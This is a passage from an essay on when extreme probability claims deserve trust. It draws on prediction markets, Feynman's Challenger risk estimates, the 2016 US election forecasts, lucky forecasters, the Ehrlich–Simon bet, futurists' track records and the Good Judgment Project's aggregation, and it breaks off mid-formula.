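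Prices in prediction markets tend to err in the opposite direction. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so people read its price in cents as a probability. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi, a US exchange, from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, a 5-cent contract pays out only about 2% of the time, and the other side, at 95 cents, wins about 98% of the time. Prices near the ends were not extreme enough on average, a pattern that *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) traces back to research on more than 20,000 horse races. The error varies by market and over time. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that sports prices on Kalshi were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life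 but not close to its expiry. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found political prices too close to 50% and weather prices too extreme in a contract's last two days, though the analysis covered only prices from 5 to 95 cents. Kalshi doesn't allow prices below 1 cent or above 99, so its traders can't express a probability of 99.9%.

### Conditions for trusting an extreme claim

Weather forecasters and bridge experts judge the same kind of event repeatedly, soon find out whether they were right, and can see their scores. The causes of those events also stay much the same from month to month. Tetlock's political experts had little of this. The tournament volunteers had regular practice, fairly quick results and constant scoring, which was enough to make them well calibrated on average, but events they called certain still sometimes failed to happen. The nuclear specialists did well without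 quick results, on a subject whose causes are fairly well understood.

The groups differed in other ways, including how hard their questions were, so the comparison can't prove which condition matters most. But stability probably matters most near 0 and 1, because a 99% claim is about how rare exceptions are, and a long record shows this only if the next case arises in the same way as the earlier ones. Three hundred correct forecasts of rain support a claim of 99% about tomorrow's rain, but they are little evidence for the same person's 99% for a coup.

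For a political claim with no comparable record behind it, an error rate of 15–25% is a more realistic starting point than the speaker's stated 1% or less. The exception is a claim that only repeats an extreme base rate. For example, the chance that Iceland will announce a nuclear weapon next year is very close to zero, whatever the speaker's forecasting record, because countries rarely make such announcements and Iceland has done so little to prepare.

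## Extreme numbers from a model: the Space Shuttle and the 2016 US election

Extreme numbers can also come from technical analysis. An engineer can work out a failure rate from test records, and a statistician can simulate an election ten million times. The resulting probabilities still depend on assumptions that somebody chose, even though they look more objective than a pundit's "sure thing".

### The Space Shuttle

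The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

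People disagreed just as widely about the main engines alone. Management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own rough estimate on 250,000 seconds of running time, in which the engines had failed seriously about 16 times, though only three times in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this meant at least one surprise per 500 engine flights, not counting the problems that engineers knew about and hadn't solved.

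Solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters, had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each Shuttle carried two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets were unmanned, and that for a vehicle with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

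The Shuttle's first 24 flights returned safely before Challenger was lost on the 25th, but that record gave little support to management's figure of 1 in 100,000. Even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would return safely. Their success therefore favored 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100 by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

Those flights had also produced warning signs. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data and was not based on an understanding of the cause.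 Some of the measured erosion was twice what the curve predicted.

NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk per flight is a constant *p*, the chance of exactly two losses is 9,045 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)^133. This chance is 24% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and about one in a million at 1 in 100,000, so the outcome was about 260,000 times more probable under the engineers' figure.

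The comparison is a little unfair to management, because Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after Challenger, when they already knew about one of the two losses. But the 110 later flights alone, with one loss, still favor 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000 by more than 300 to 1. The true risk also changed as NASA modified the Shuttle, but no plausible pattern of changes would make 1 in 100,000 credible.

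Even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA recalculated the risk at earlier milestones using what it had learned in 30 years of flying. The real odds of a disaster had been much higher than 1 in 100, according to a newspaper report on the results quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). The space news site collectSPACE reported that the Shuttle was ten times safer by the end of the program than on its first flight in 1981. The early risk was probably not far above 1 in 10, because a risk of 1 in 10 per flight would have left only an 8% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a disaster.

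NASA already had the record of earlier rockets, the engine tests and the eroded seals, which all pointed to a risk far above 1 in 100,000. The Shuttle program's manager, John Shannon, said there was "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, which may be true of the exact number.

### Why some models gave Clinton 98% or 99%

Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in the 2016 US presidential election. Two days earlier, the neuroscientist Sam Wang explained why his site, the Princeton Election Consortium, had for some time given Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. Clinton won 98% of the 10 million elections that HuffPost simulated. On Election Day, HuffPost's *It’s Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016) said Trump had "essentially no path" to victory. FiveThirtyEight, run by the statistician Nate Silver, gave Clinton a 71% chance.

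All three relied on much the same polls, and their averages showed similar leads for Clinton. They differed over how wrong the polls might be as a group. Each poll samples only some voters, so its error is partly due to chance, and these chance errors mostly cancel out in an average. But polls can also all miss in the same direction. Wang thought a likely cause in 2016 was that undecided Republicans returned to their party late in the race, which would have affected every poll taken earlier.

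Averaging polls does not remove an error they share. Suppose each of 25 polls has a typical chance error of 3 percentage points. The typical chance error in their average is 3/√25, or 0.6 points. If the polls also have a typical shared error of 2 points, the total is √(0.6² + 2²), or 2.1 points. Adding 75 more polls cuts the chance error to 0.3 points but only lowers the total to 2.0 points.

Shared errors matter even more when a candidate needs to win several states at once. *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, starts from FiveThirtyEight's estimates that Trump had a 23% chance in Pennsylvania and a 16.5% chance in Wisconsin. If the results were independent, his chance of winning both would be 3.8%. Allowing for how often the two states had voted the same way in the past raises this to 11.4%. HuffPost's figures for single states, before it allowed for national trends,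 gave Trump 0.7% in Pennsylvania, 0.8% in Michigan and 0.6% in Wisconsin. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives about a one in 3 million chance of winning all three states, as Trump did.

HuffPost only partly made that mistake. It linked the states in its simulations according to how their votes had moved together from 1932 to 2012. But to allow for an error shared by all the polls, it used the uncertainty in its average of national polls. That uncertainty can be small when many polls agree, even if they are all wrong.

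Wang did allow for a shared error, but made it too small. As Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, explains, he first combined the state polls as if their errors were independent. He then worked out how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie, which was 2.6 points. The last step was to estimate the chance that the polls were off by that much in Clinton's favor. He used a bell-shaped curve with extra room for large errors (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), so the answer depended on a single number, the typical size of the shared error. Applying his method to different values gives:

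| Assumed shared error | Chance that Clinton wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 0.8 points | 98% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 2 points | 86% |
| 4 points | 72% |

Wang had assumed a shared error of less than one point. In a post at the Princeton Election Consortium (2016) that December, he wrote that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four points. This choice alone is enough to explain almost all of the gap between 99% and 71%. The day after the election, Wang said in *Looking ahead* (2016) that he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five.

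Wang chose a small number because his method had missed by an average of only 0.6 points over six presidential elections. Six elections are too few to support 99%. By the reasoning behind the surgeons' 3/*n* formula, something that has never happened in six tries could still have a chance as high as 39%. Wang set the number months before the election, when it seemed unimportant. In a later blog post for the Princeton Election Consortium, he says he neglected to revisit it, and that by October it seemed inappropriate to change it suddenly. On Election Day he published a revised probability of 93%, using an error of 1.1 points and a slightly smaller lead.

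An overconfident model can end up further from the truth than a cautious one when both use the same bad data. Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) compares two simple models of a state like Michigan, where Clinton led by 3.5 points in the polls. One gives her a 70% chance and the other 99%. If the modelers had known that the polls overstated her lead by four points, the first model would have given her 47% and the second 37%. The second estimate is lower because that model overreacts to small deficits as well as small leads.

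Different kinds of evidence can share an error too. The statistician Andrew Gelman and a colleague updated their forecast with early-voting tallies, which favored Clinton, as the polls did. Gelman (2016), in *Election forecasting updating error*, says the agreement gave them "a false feeling of near-certainty". Their model linked polling errors across states but treated errors in the early-voting estimates as independent. Agreement among polls also reassured HuffPost's forecaster, who wrote in a post-mortem for the site that she saw no reason to question them because they had always shown Clinton ahead in the states Clinton needed.

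The forecaster behind Votamatic argued that no reasonable model based on polls could have predicted a Trump victory. I think this is right about who the favorite was, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 98%. A forecaster could accept every poll and still ask how often polls miss by three points. Before the vote, Silver called 98% or 99% "not defensible" on the evidence, in a tweet quoted by Washington Monthly (2016).

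### How much one miss counts

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance and HuffPost gave him 2%. Dividing one by the other, his victory favors FiveThirtyEight's model by about 14 to 1. It favors FiveThirtyEight over Wang's 99% by 29 to 1, but over his revised 93% by only about 4 to 1. (The natural logarithm of each ratio is the gap between the two forecasters' logarithmic scores.)

A ratio of 14 is strong evidence from a single event. Someone who had thought HuffPost's model ten times as likely to be right as FiveThirtyEight's should then have favored FiveThirtyEight's, but only by 14 to 10. If Clinton had won, the result would have favored HuffPost's by 98/71, or 1.4 to 1. A forecaster who says 98% when a rival says 71% needs about eight correct forecasts to make up for one miss.

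The result doesn't show that 71% was the right number. Someone who gave each candidate a 50% chance beats FiveThirtyEight by 1.7 to 1 on this test, and someone who was 99% sure of Trump beats it by 3.4 to 1. One miss can be strong evidence against an extreme claim, but finding the best of the other forecasts takes more cases, or a reason to believe one model's assumptions over another's.

FiveThirtyEight and Wang favored the same candidate in every state, and both were wrong about five: Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. According to Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016), five misses was the most likely number under FiveThirtyEight's probabilities and at the high end of what was reasonable under Wang's. This is further evidence in favor of FiveThirtyEight, but it is weaker than it would be if the misses were independent, because one shared error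 in the polls probably explains most of them.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Wang's 99% was the chance of a Clinton victory if his assumptions were right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that every calculated probability is conditional in this way. The paper focuses on reports that put a tiny probability on a global catastrophe, and offers a way to correct for the chance that a report's argument is wrong.

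An argument is either sound or unsound, and the event might happen in either case. The two cases can't both be true, so their contributions add up:

P(event) = P(argument sound) × P(event if sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(event if unsound)

A report gives only the probability of the event assuming the report's argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed and a fallback probability, which is the probability they would give the event if they learned the argument was flawed.

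Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the overall probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so if the catastrophe did happen, the report was probably wrong.

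The same correction lowers probabilities near 1. If an argument gives a probability of 99.9%, with a 20% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 10%, the total is 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82%. Replacing 99.9% with 99.9999% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. To keep the total at 99% with the same fallback, the reader would have to believe that the chance of a flaw was at most about 1%.

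The correction matters mainly for extreme claims. A small chance that the argument is flawed barely changes an estimate of 10%, but it can greatly raise an estimate of one in a billion, because the probability we would use if the argument were flawed is almost certainly higher.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model can leave something out. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 US nuclear test, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The background theory can also be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. Wang's error was of the second kind, since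 his arithmetic was fine but his model allowed too little for an important factor.

These flaws are common enough that the chance of one is far larger than a tiny calculated probability. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

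One of their cases is a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. The study put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula needs a fallback estimate for when the argument is wrong, as well as the chance of error.

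### When the inputs are guesses

The reader's two numbers are guesses, which may seem a poor replacement for a careful calculation. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate either number accurately, but argue that crude estimates are enough to change how we should see an extreme result. Readers who take a report at face value are also guessing, because they assume its chance of being flawed is zero. Ord and colleagues then apply the reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should believe the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

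The reply is a good reason not to accept the extreme number, but it is less useful for finding the right one. The table shows how a calculated 99.9% changes under different guesses.

| Chance of a flaw | Total with a 10% fallback | Total with a 50% fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| 20% | 81.9% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 75.0% |

The fallback can matter even more near 0. In the one-in-a-billion example, lowering the fallback from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million cuts the total from one in a million to two in a billion. Someone using the formula should try several fallback values and report the range of results.

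The fallback should come from a base rate where there is one. For the Shuttle, Feynman's hopeful figure of 1 in 100 per booster gives about 1 in 50 per flight. A reader who gave NASA management's argument only a 10% chance of being flawed would still have put the total risk at about 1 in 500, which is 200 times management's figure. A reader can estimate the chance of a flaw from how often similar claims have failed. The 82% in the earlier example implies an 18% failure rate, which is within the 15–25% suggested above for political claims without a comparable record.

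Making a general allowance for model error doesn't replace correcting a specific error. A reader who put Clinton's chances at 50% if the model was flawed would have needed a 56% chance of a flaw to lower HuffPost's 98% to 71%, and few people would have distrusted a serious model that much. Estimating how large a shared polling error might be was a better way to reach a sensible number.

A second argument for the same conclusion can make it much less likely that all the arguments for it are flawed. If each of two arguments has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments that rest on the same assumption can fail together, as the polls did.

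Despite these problems, some extreme probabilities are reliable. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery without being able to trust probabilities below one in a million. The organizers can do so because they know how the draw works and can test it.

The formula is meant for probabilities that come directly from an argument or a model. Someone who says "99%, and I've allowed for the chance that I'm wrong" has already tried to make the correction, and applying it again in full would count the same doubt twice. A reader should therefore check whether a stated number already allows for mistakes in the argument before applying the formula.

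## Forecasters known for one correct extreme call

Some forecasters claim credibility because they once predicted a crash or an invention when almost nobody else did, and journalists still seek their opinions. An extreme call here means a prediction far from other people's, which isn't the same as a probability near 0 or 1. The two overlap when someone gives 99% to an event that most people think unlikely.

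A selection effect makes these successes hard to judge. If 1,000 commentators each make one prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right by luck, and the public will hear much more about them than about the other 990.

### The Wall Street Journal's economists

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a famous correct forecast can be a sign of poor judgment, not just luck. They support this with a formal model, two lab experiments and economists' forecasts published by the Wall Street Journal. The Journal data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. A critical post on the investing site Daily Speculations gives the period as mid-2002 to mid-2005. A forecast or outcome counted as extreme if it was more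 than 20% above or below the average prediction. If the average inflation forecast was 2%, that meant above 2.4% or below 1.6%.

Economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record in the survey. This analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). The most accurate economists stayed closest to the conventional view.

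Denrell's example of a lucky hit is Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was closest to the actual outcome in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation, and credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. But the Wall Street Journal later congratulated Sohn and four other economists on their January 2024 forecasts.

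The Daily Speculations post fairly objects that three years is a short period. Three years of quarterly forecasts give only about a dozen rounds, and one surprise in the economy affects every forecaster in a round. The survey also scored single numbers, so an economist who expected 2% inflation but saw a 10% chance of 6% would have had to write something near 2% and would have received no credit for the warning. The result therefore applies to people who predict that an extreme event will happen, and much less to those who give it a modest probability.

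### Why noisy forecasters get the hits

Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that people who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, so they also predict them correctly more often.

Suppose, for example, that 100 economists predict each year whether inflation will jump, and that it jumps in one year out of 20. Eighty of them are steady and predict a jump only when they have strong evidence. The other 20 are noisy and predict one whenever something catches their attention.

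| | Steady | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of economists | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of predicting a jump when one is coming | 2.5% | 40% |
| Chance of predicting a jump when none is coming | 0.1% | 20% |
| Expected number who predict the jump correctly | 2 | 8 |
| Expected wrong forecasts per person in 20 years | 1.0 | 4.4 |

When the jump comes, about ten economists can say they predicted it, and eight of them are noisy. If everyone keeps forecasting the same way for another 20 years, those ten will average 3.7 wrong forecasts each, compared with 1.4 for the 90 who missed the jump.

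The next warning from a noisy economist is also weaker evidence than one from a steady economist. The prior probability of a jump is 5%, or odds of 1:19. A noisy economist is twice as likely to predict a jump when one is coming as when one isn't, so the warning raises the probability to about 10%. A steady economist's warning has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises it to 57%.

If we count only hits, two hits are stronger evidence than one that an economist is noisy. The odds rise from 4:1 after one hit to 64:1 after two, because each hit is 16 times as likely to come from a noisy economist. This is consistent with the case of the analyst who had six correct extreme forecasts and the worst record. Denrell also says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill.

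The conclusion changes once we count false alarms. A noisy economist has a 1.4% chance of getting through 19 ordinary years without a false alarm, while a steady economist has a 98% chance. The odds are therefore about 17:1 that someone with one hit and no false alarms in 20 years is steady. Repeated success is impressive if the person made few other extreme predictions.

We also can't infer poor judgment from a hit when the forecaster had private information. Suppose we replace the 20 noisy economists with 20 who see unpublished price data. They too predict 40% of jumps, but they raise false alarms in only 0.1% of ordinary years. Eight of the ten hits again come from this group, but its members are now the best forecasters in the survey. A reader who knows only about the hit can't tell whether the forecaster was noisy or well informed. It helps to ask what the forecaster knew that others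 didn't, and whether it was good evidence. Strong sales at one jeans maker, for example, are weak evidence about national inflation.

An entrepreneur's success tends to raise the chances of later success, and Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023) show in *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders* that this changes how much a success reveals about competence. A company that gets lucky one year has more money and customers the next, so its second success is partly a result of the first. Inflation forecasts don't have this problem, because being right about inflation once doesn't make it easier to be right again.

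### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

Judging a forecaster by one famous failure can mislead as much as judging by one famous success. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programs. He also said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon thought population growth would bring more inventions and more plentiful resources, and challenged Ehrlich to bet on it.

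In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and put $200 on each. Simon would pay them the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, and they would pay him if it fell. By 1990 all five metals were cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. Many people took this as proof that Ehrlich's whole view of scarcity was wrong.

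The result depended heavily on the decade. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average return of 12.8%, and 1980–1990 was among the 15 worst periods for him. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* replied that prices should be compared with wages, since what matters is how long people must work to buy the metals. On that measure, Simon would have won 54.2% of the ten-year periods from 1900 to 2019. The original bet was void if the United States was at war on the closing date, and excluding the war years raises Simon's share to 69.9%.

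These percentages look more precise than they are, because the periods overlap. The decade from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with the one from 1981 to 1991, so a century of prices provides only about ten separate tests. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count in which Simon won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century. A single bet is therefore weak evidence. Even if Simon had a 70% chance of winning under his own theory and a 38% chance under Ehrlich's, his victory would favor his theory by only 1.8 to 1.

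The loss would count much more against someone who had been 99% sure that prices would rise. That person would have given Simon a 1% chance of winning, so the result would favor a forecaster who gave him 38% by 38 to 1. But Ehrlich didn't give a probability, and accepting the bet shows only that he expected to come out ahead on average. Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*.

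The bet also measured only part of what Ehrlich was worried about. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not whether resources as a whole are running out. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend after Ehrlich's death that March, reports that Ehrlich admitted to the friend that he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets drive down metal prices. But the article defends him on the grounds that clean air and a stable climate have no market price, so a bet on metals left them out.

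Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. Simon refused, objecting that the trends were too indirectly related to human welfare. He would have lost on 11 of the 15. Ehrlich's wins wouldn't have shown much forecasting skill, though, because many of the trends were well established, including the rise in carbon dioxide. Someone who assumed that every trend would continue would have done as well as Ehrlich.

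The forecast of mass starvation is better evidence about Ehrlich's record than either bet. It named a decade and a death toll and didn't allow for the possibility that the famine would be averted. New strains of wheat and rice raised harvests, and no famine on that scale occurred. Choosing a different starting year can't change this result, because the forecast specified the 1970s. People still argue over how to weigh this failure against the rest of Ehrlich's work. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) responded in December to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called Ehrlich a visionary.

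People who lose such bets often blame luck, whichever side they are on. Donella Meadows describes a $100 bet on global temperatures that climate scientist James Hansen won within six months, when 1990 set a record on all three agreed measures. The loser kept his view and said Hansen had "lucked out".

### Scoring the futurists

Scoring everything a person predicted avoids relying on one hit or miss. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to do this for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky (2022) explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that the three became famous for entertaining stories, so choosing them didn't select for people whose predictions had come true. Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction and rated each prediction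 for accuracy and for difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend to go on. Karnofsky looked at predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of them turned out to have poor records, so he added some people he remembered as good forecasters, which he acknowledges may have introduced bias.

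| Forecaster | Scored by | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov, writer | Arb | about 50% |
| Arthur C. Clarke, writer | Arb | about 50% |
| Robert Heinlein, writer | Arb | about 35% |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | Luu | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Luu | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Luu | 100% |

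Luu found that the poor forecasters tended to apply a few big ideas to every subject, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, and seldom examined their past errors. The better ones usually knew their subject in depth.

The scores depend heavily on who grades them. Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis supported this figure with a list of 147 predictions, of which 115 had supposedly come true and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu graded the same list and got 7%. Without those 12 near misses the claimed rate would still be 78%, so most of the disagreement must be over whether the predicted things happened at all rather than when.

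A grader can interpret a vague prediction generously enough to count it as correct. Some people credit the inventor Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin, because he expected a new way of accounting for wealth based on energy, and mining Bitcoin uses energy. Luu points out that Bitcoin is far from the system Fuller described. A forecaster can also guarantee a correct prediction by predicting both outcomes. Heinlein wrote that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that the common cold would be conquered.

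A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Caplan got 100% by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's 50% because many of the predictions were detailed and not obvious, and he judged the three writers' overall record "fine". Luu thinks futurists have a bad record and, according to a summary by Linch (2022), counts it as evidence against current attempts at long-range prediction. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark to settle the question. He also has a stake in it, because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

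Some of this disagreement disappears if we ask how much a prediction should change a reader's probability. Suppose a typical detailed prediction by Asimov had a 10% chance of coming true by default. A 50% hit rate would then mean that his predicting something was useful evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of 9. But a reader who took each prediction as certain would have been wrong half the time. Arb didn't record how confident the writers were, so we can't tell from the scores whether the writers made that mistake too.

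### A thousand scored predictions

A reader can answer that question from a complete record that includes probabilities. One amateur forecaster logged predictions for four years, until a thousand of them had resolved, and published the results. Of these, 630 were mostly about things other than the forecaster's own behavior. When those 630 were sorted into 11 groups by stated probability, the stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by an average of just under 3 percentage points. In the group near 70%, the stated probabilities implied that about 55 of 80 events would happen, and 55 did.

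The other 370 predictions were about the forecaster's own behavior and were much less accurate. Including them raised the average error to 6.25 points. The forecaster used the same quick, intuitive method for both kinds of question but was well calibrated on only one.

Even this record provides little evidence about extreme claims. Its 630 predictions are spread over 11 groups, an average of 57 per group, but supporting a probability of 99% takes about 300 predictions without a miss. People with good records are also more likely to publish them. And a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time can raise that rate to 80% by also assigning 80% to some events that are nearly certain.

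### What a usable track record needs

To judge a forecaster, a reader needs all of the person's predictions, including the forgotten ones. In the inflation example, the noisy economists and the well-informed ones had the same number of hits and could be distinguished only by their false alarms. If only some predictions are available, someone other than the forecaster or their admirers should choose which to score, using a rule fixed before looking at the outcomes.

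Each prediction also needs a probability and a date. The probability is needed to judge a miss, which could be a reasonable 60% forecast or a disastrous 99% one. A prediction with no date may never count as a miss. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. A fair score would count the first prediction as a miss and the second as a new prediction.

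The next step is to compare the score with another one on the same questions. A simple rule, such as assuming that current trends continue or that the base rate applies, makes a good comparison because beating it shows that the forecaster adds something. When many of the questions are easy, two forecasters can both be right 95% of the time, and their logarithmic scores will differ mainly because of the few surprises.

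The record also has to be long enough to judge a forecaster by. The research firm CXO Advisory graded 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 experts, an average of about 97 each. Even so, the firm considers its assessment of the group much more reliable than its ranking of individuals.

Finally, the scored questions should resemble the new one in subject, time span and rarity, since a good record of forecasting rain is weak evidence of skill at forecasting coups. If the match is poor, a reader should assume an error rate close to that of similar claims by similar people, even if the forecaster has one famous hit. For confident political forecasts, that rate was about 15–25%.

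## The Good Judgment Project: pushing an average toward 0 or 1

A reader who can't find one forecaster with a long enough record can combine the forecasts of many people. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find the best way to do this. Five university teams recruited forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities on about 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

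The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It beat a plain average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. It also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25–30%.

As part of its winning method, the team averaged its volunteers' forecasts and then moved the average closer to 0 or 1. This seems to contradict the evidence about the individual volunteers, who were slightly overconfident. Events they called certain sometimes didn't happen.

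### Weighting the forecasts

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that the team's best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and then extremized the result.

The algorithm gave more weight to forecasters who had been more accurate in the past and to those who updated their forecasts more often. Weighting by past accuracy works only if accuracy lasts, and the correlation between a forecaster's performance in one year and the next was 0.65. In the second year, the team put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom it named "superforecasters", into teams of their own. These superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people who worked alone. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes one version of the algorithm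 that also used expertise and the results of psychological tests.

Old forecasts needed discounting because questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and most people never updated their answers. Some of the methods compared in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) discount them by mixing each day's new forecasts with the previous day's combined forecast. If the new forecasts get a weight of 10%, an old one loses about half its influence in a week.

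*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, either by trading in a prediction market or by stating probabilities. The market's prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But team forecasts beat the market after the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result.

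### The extremizing formula

The last step takes a combined probability *p* and replaces it with

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

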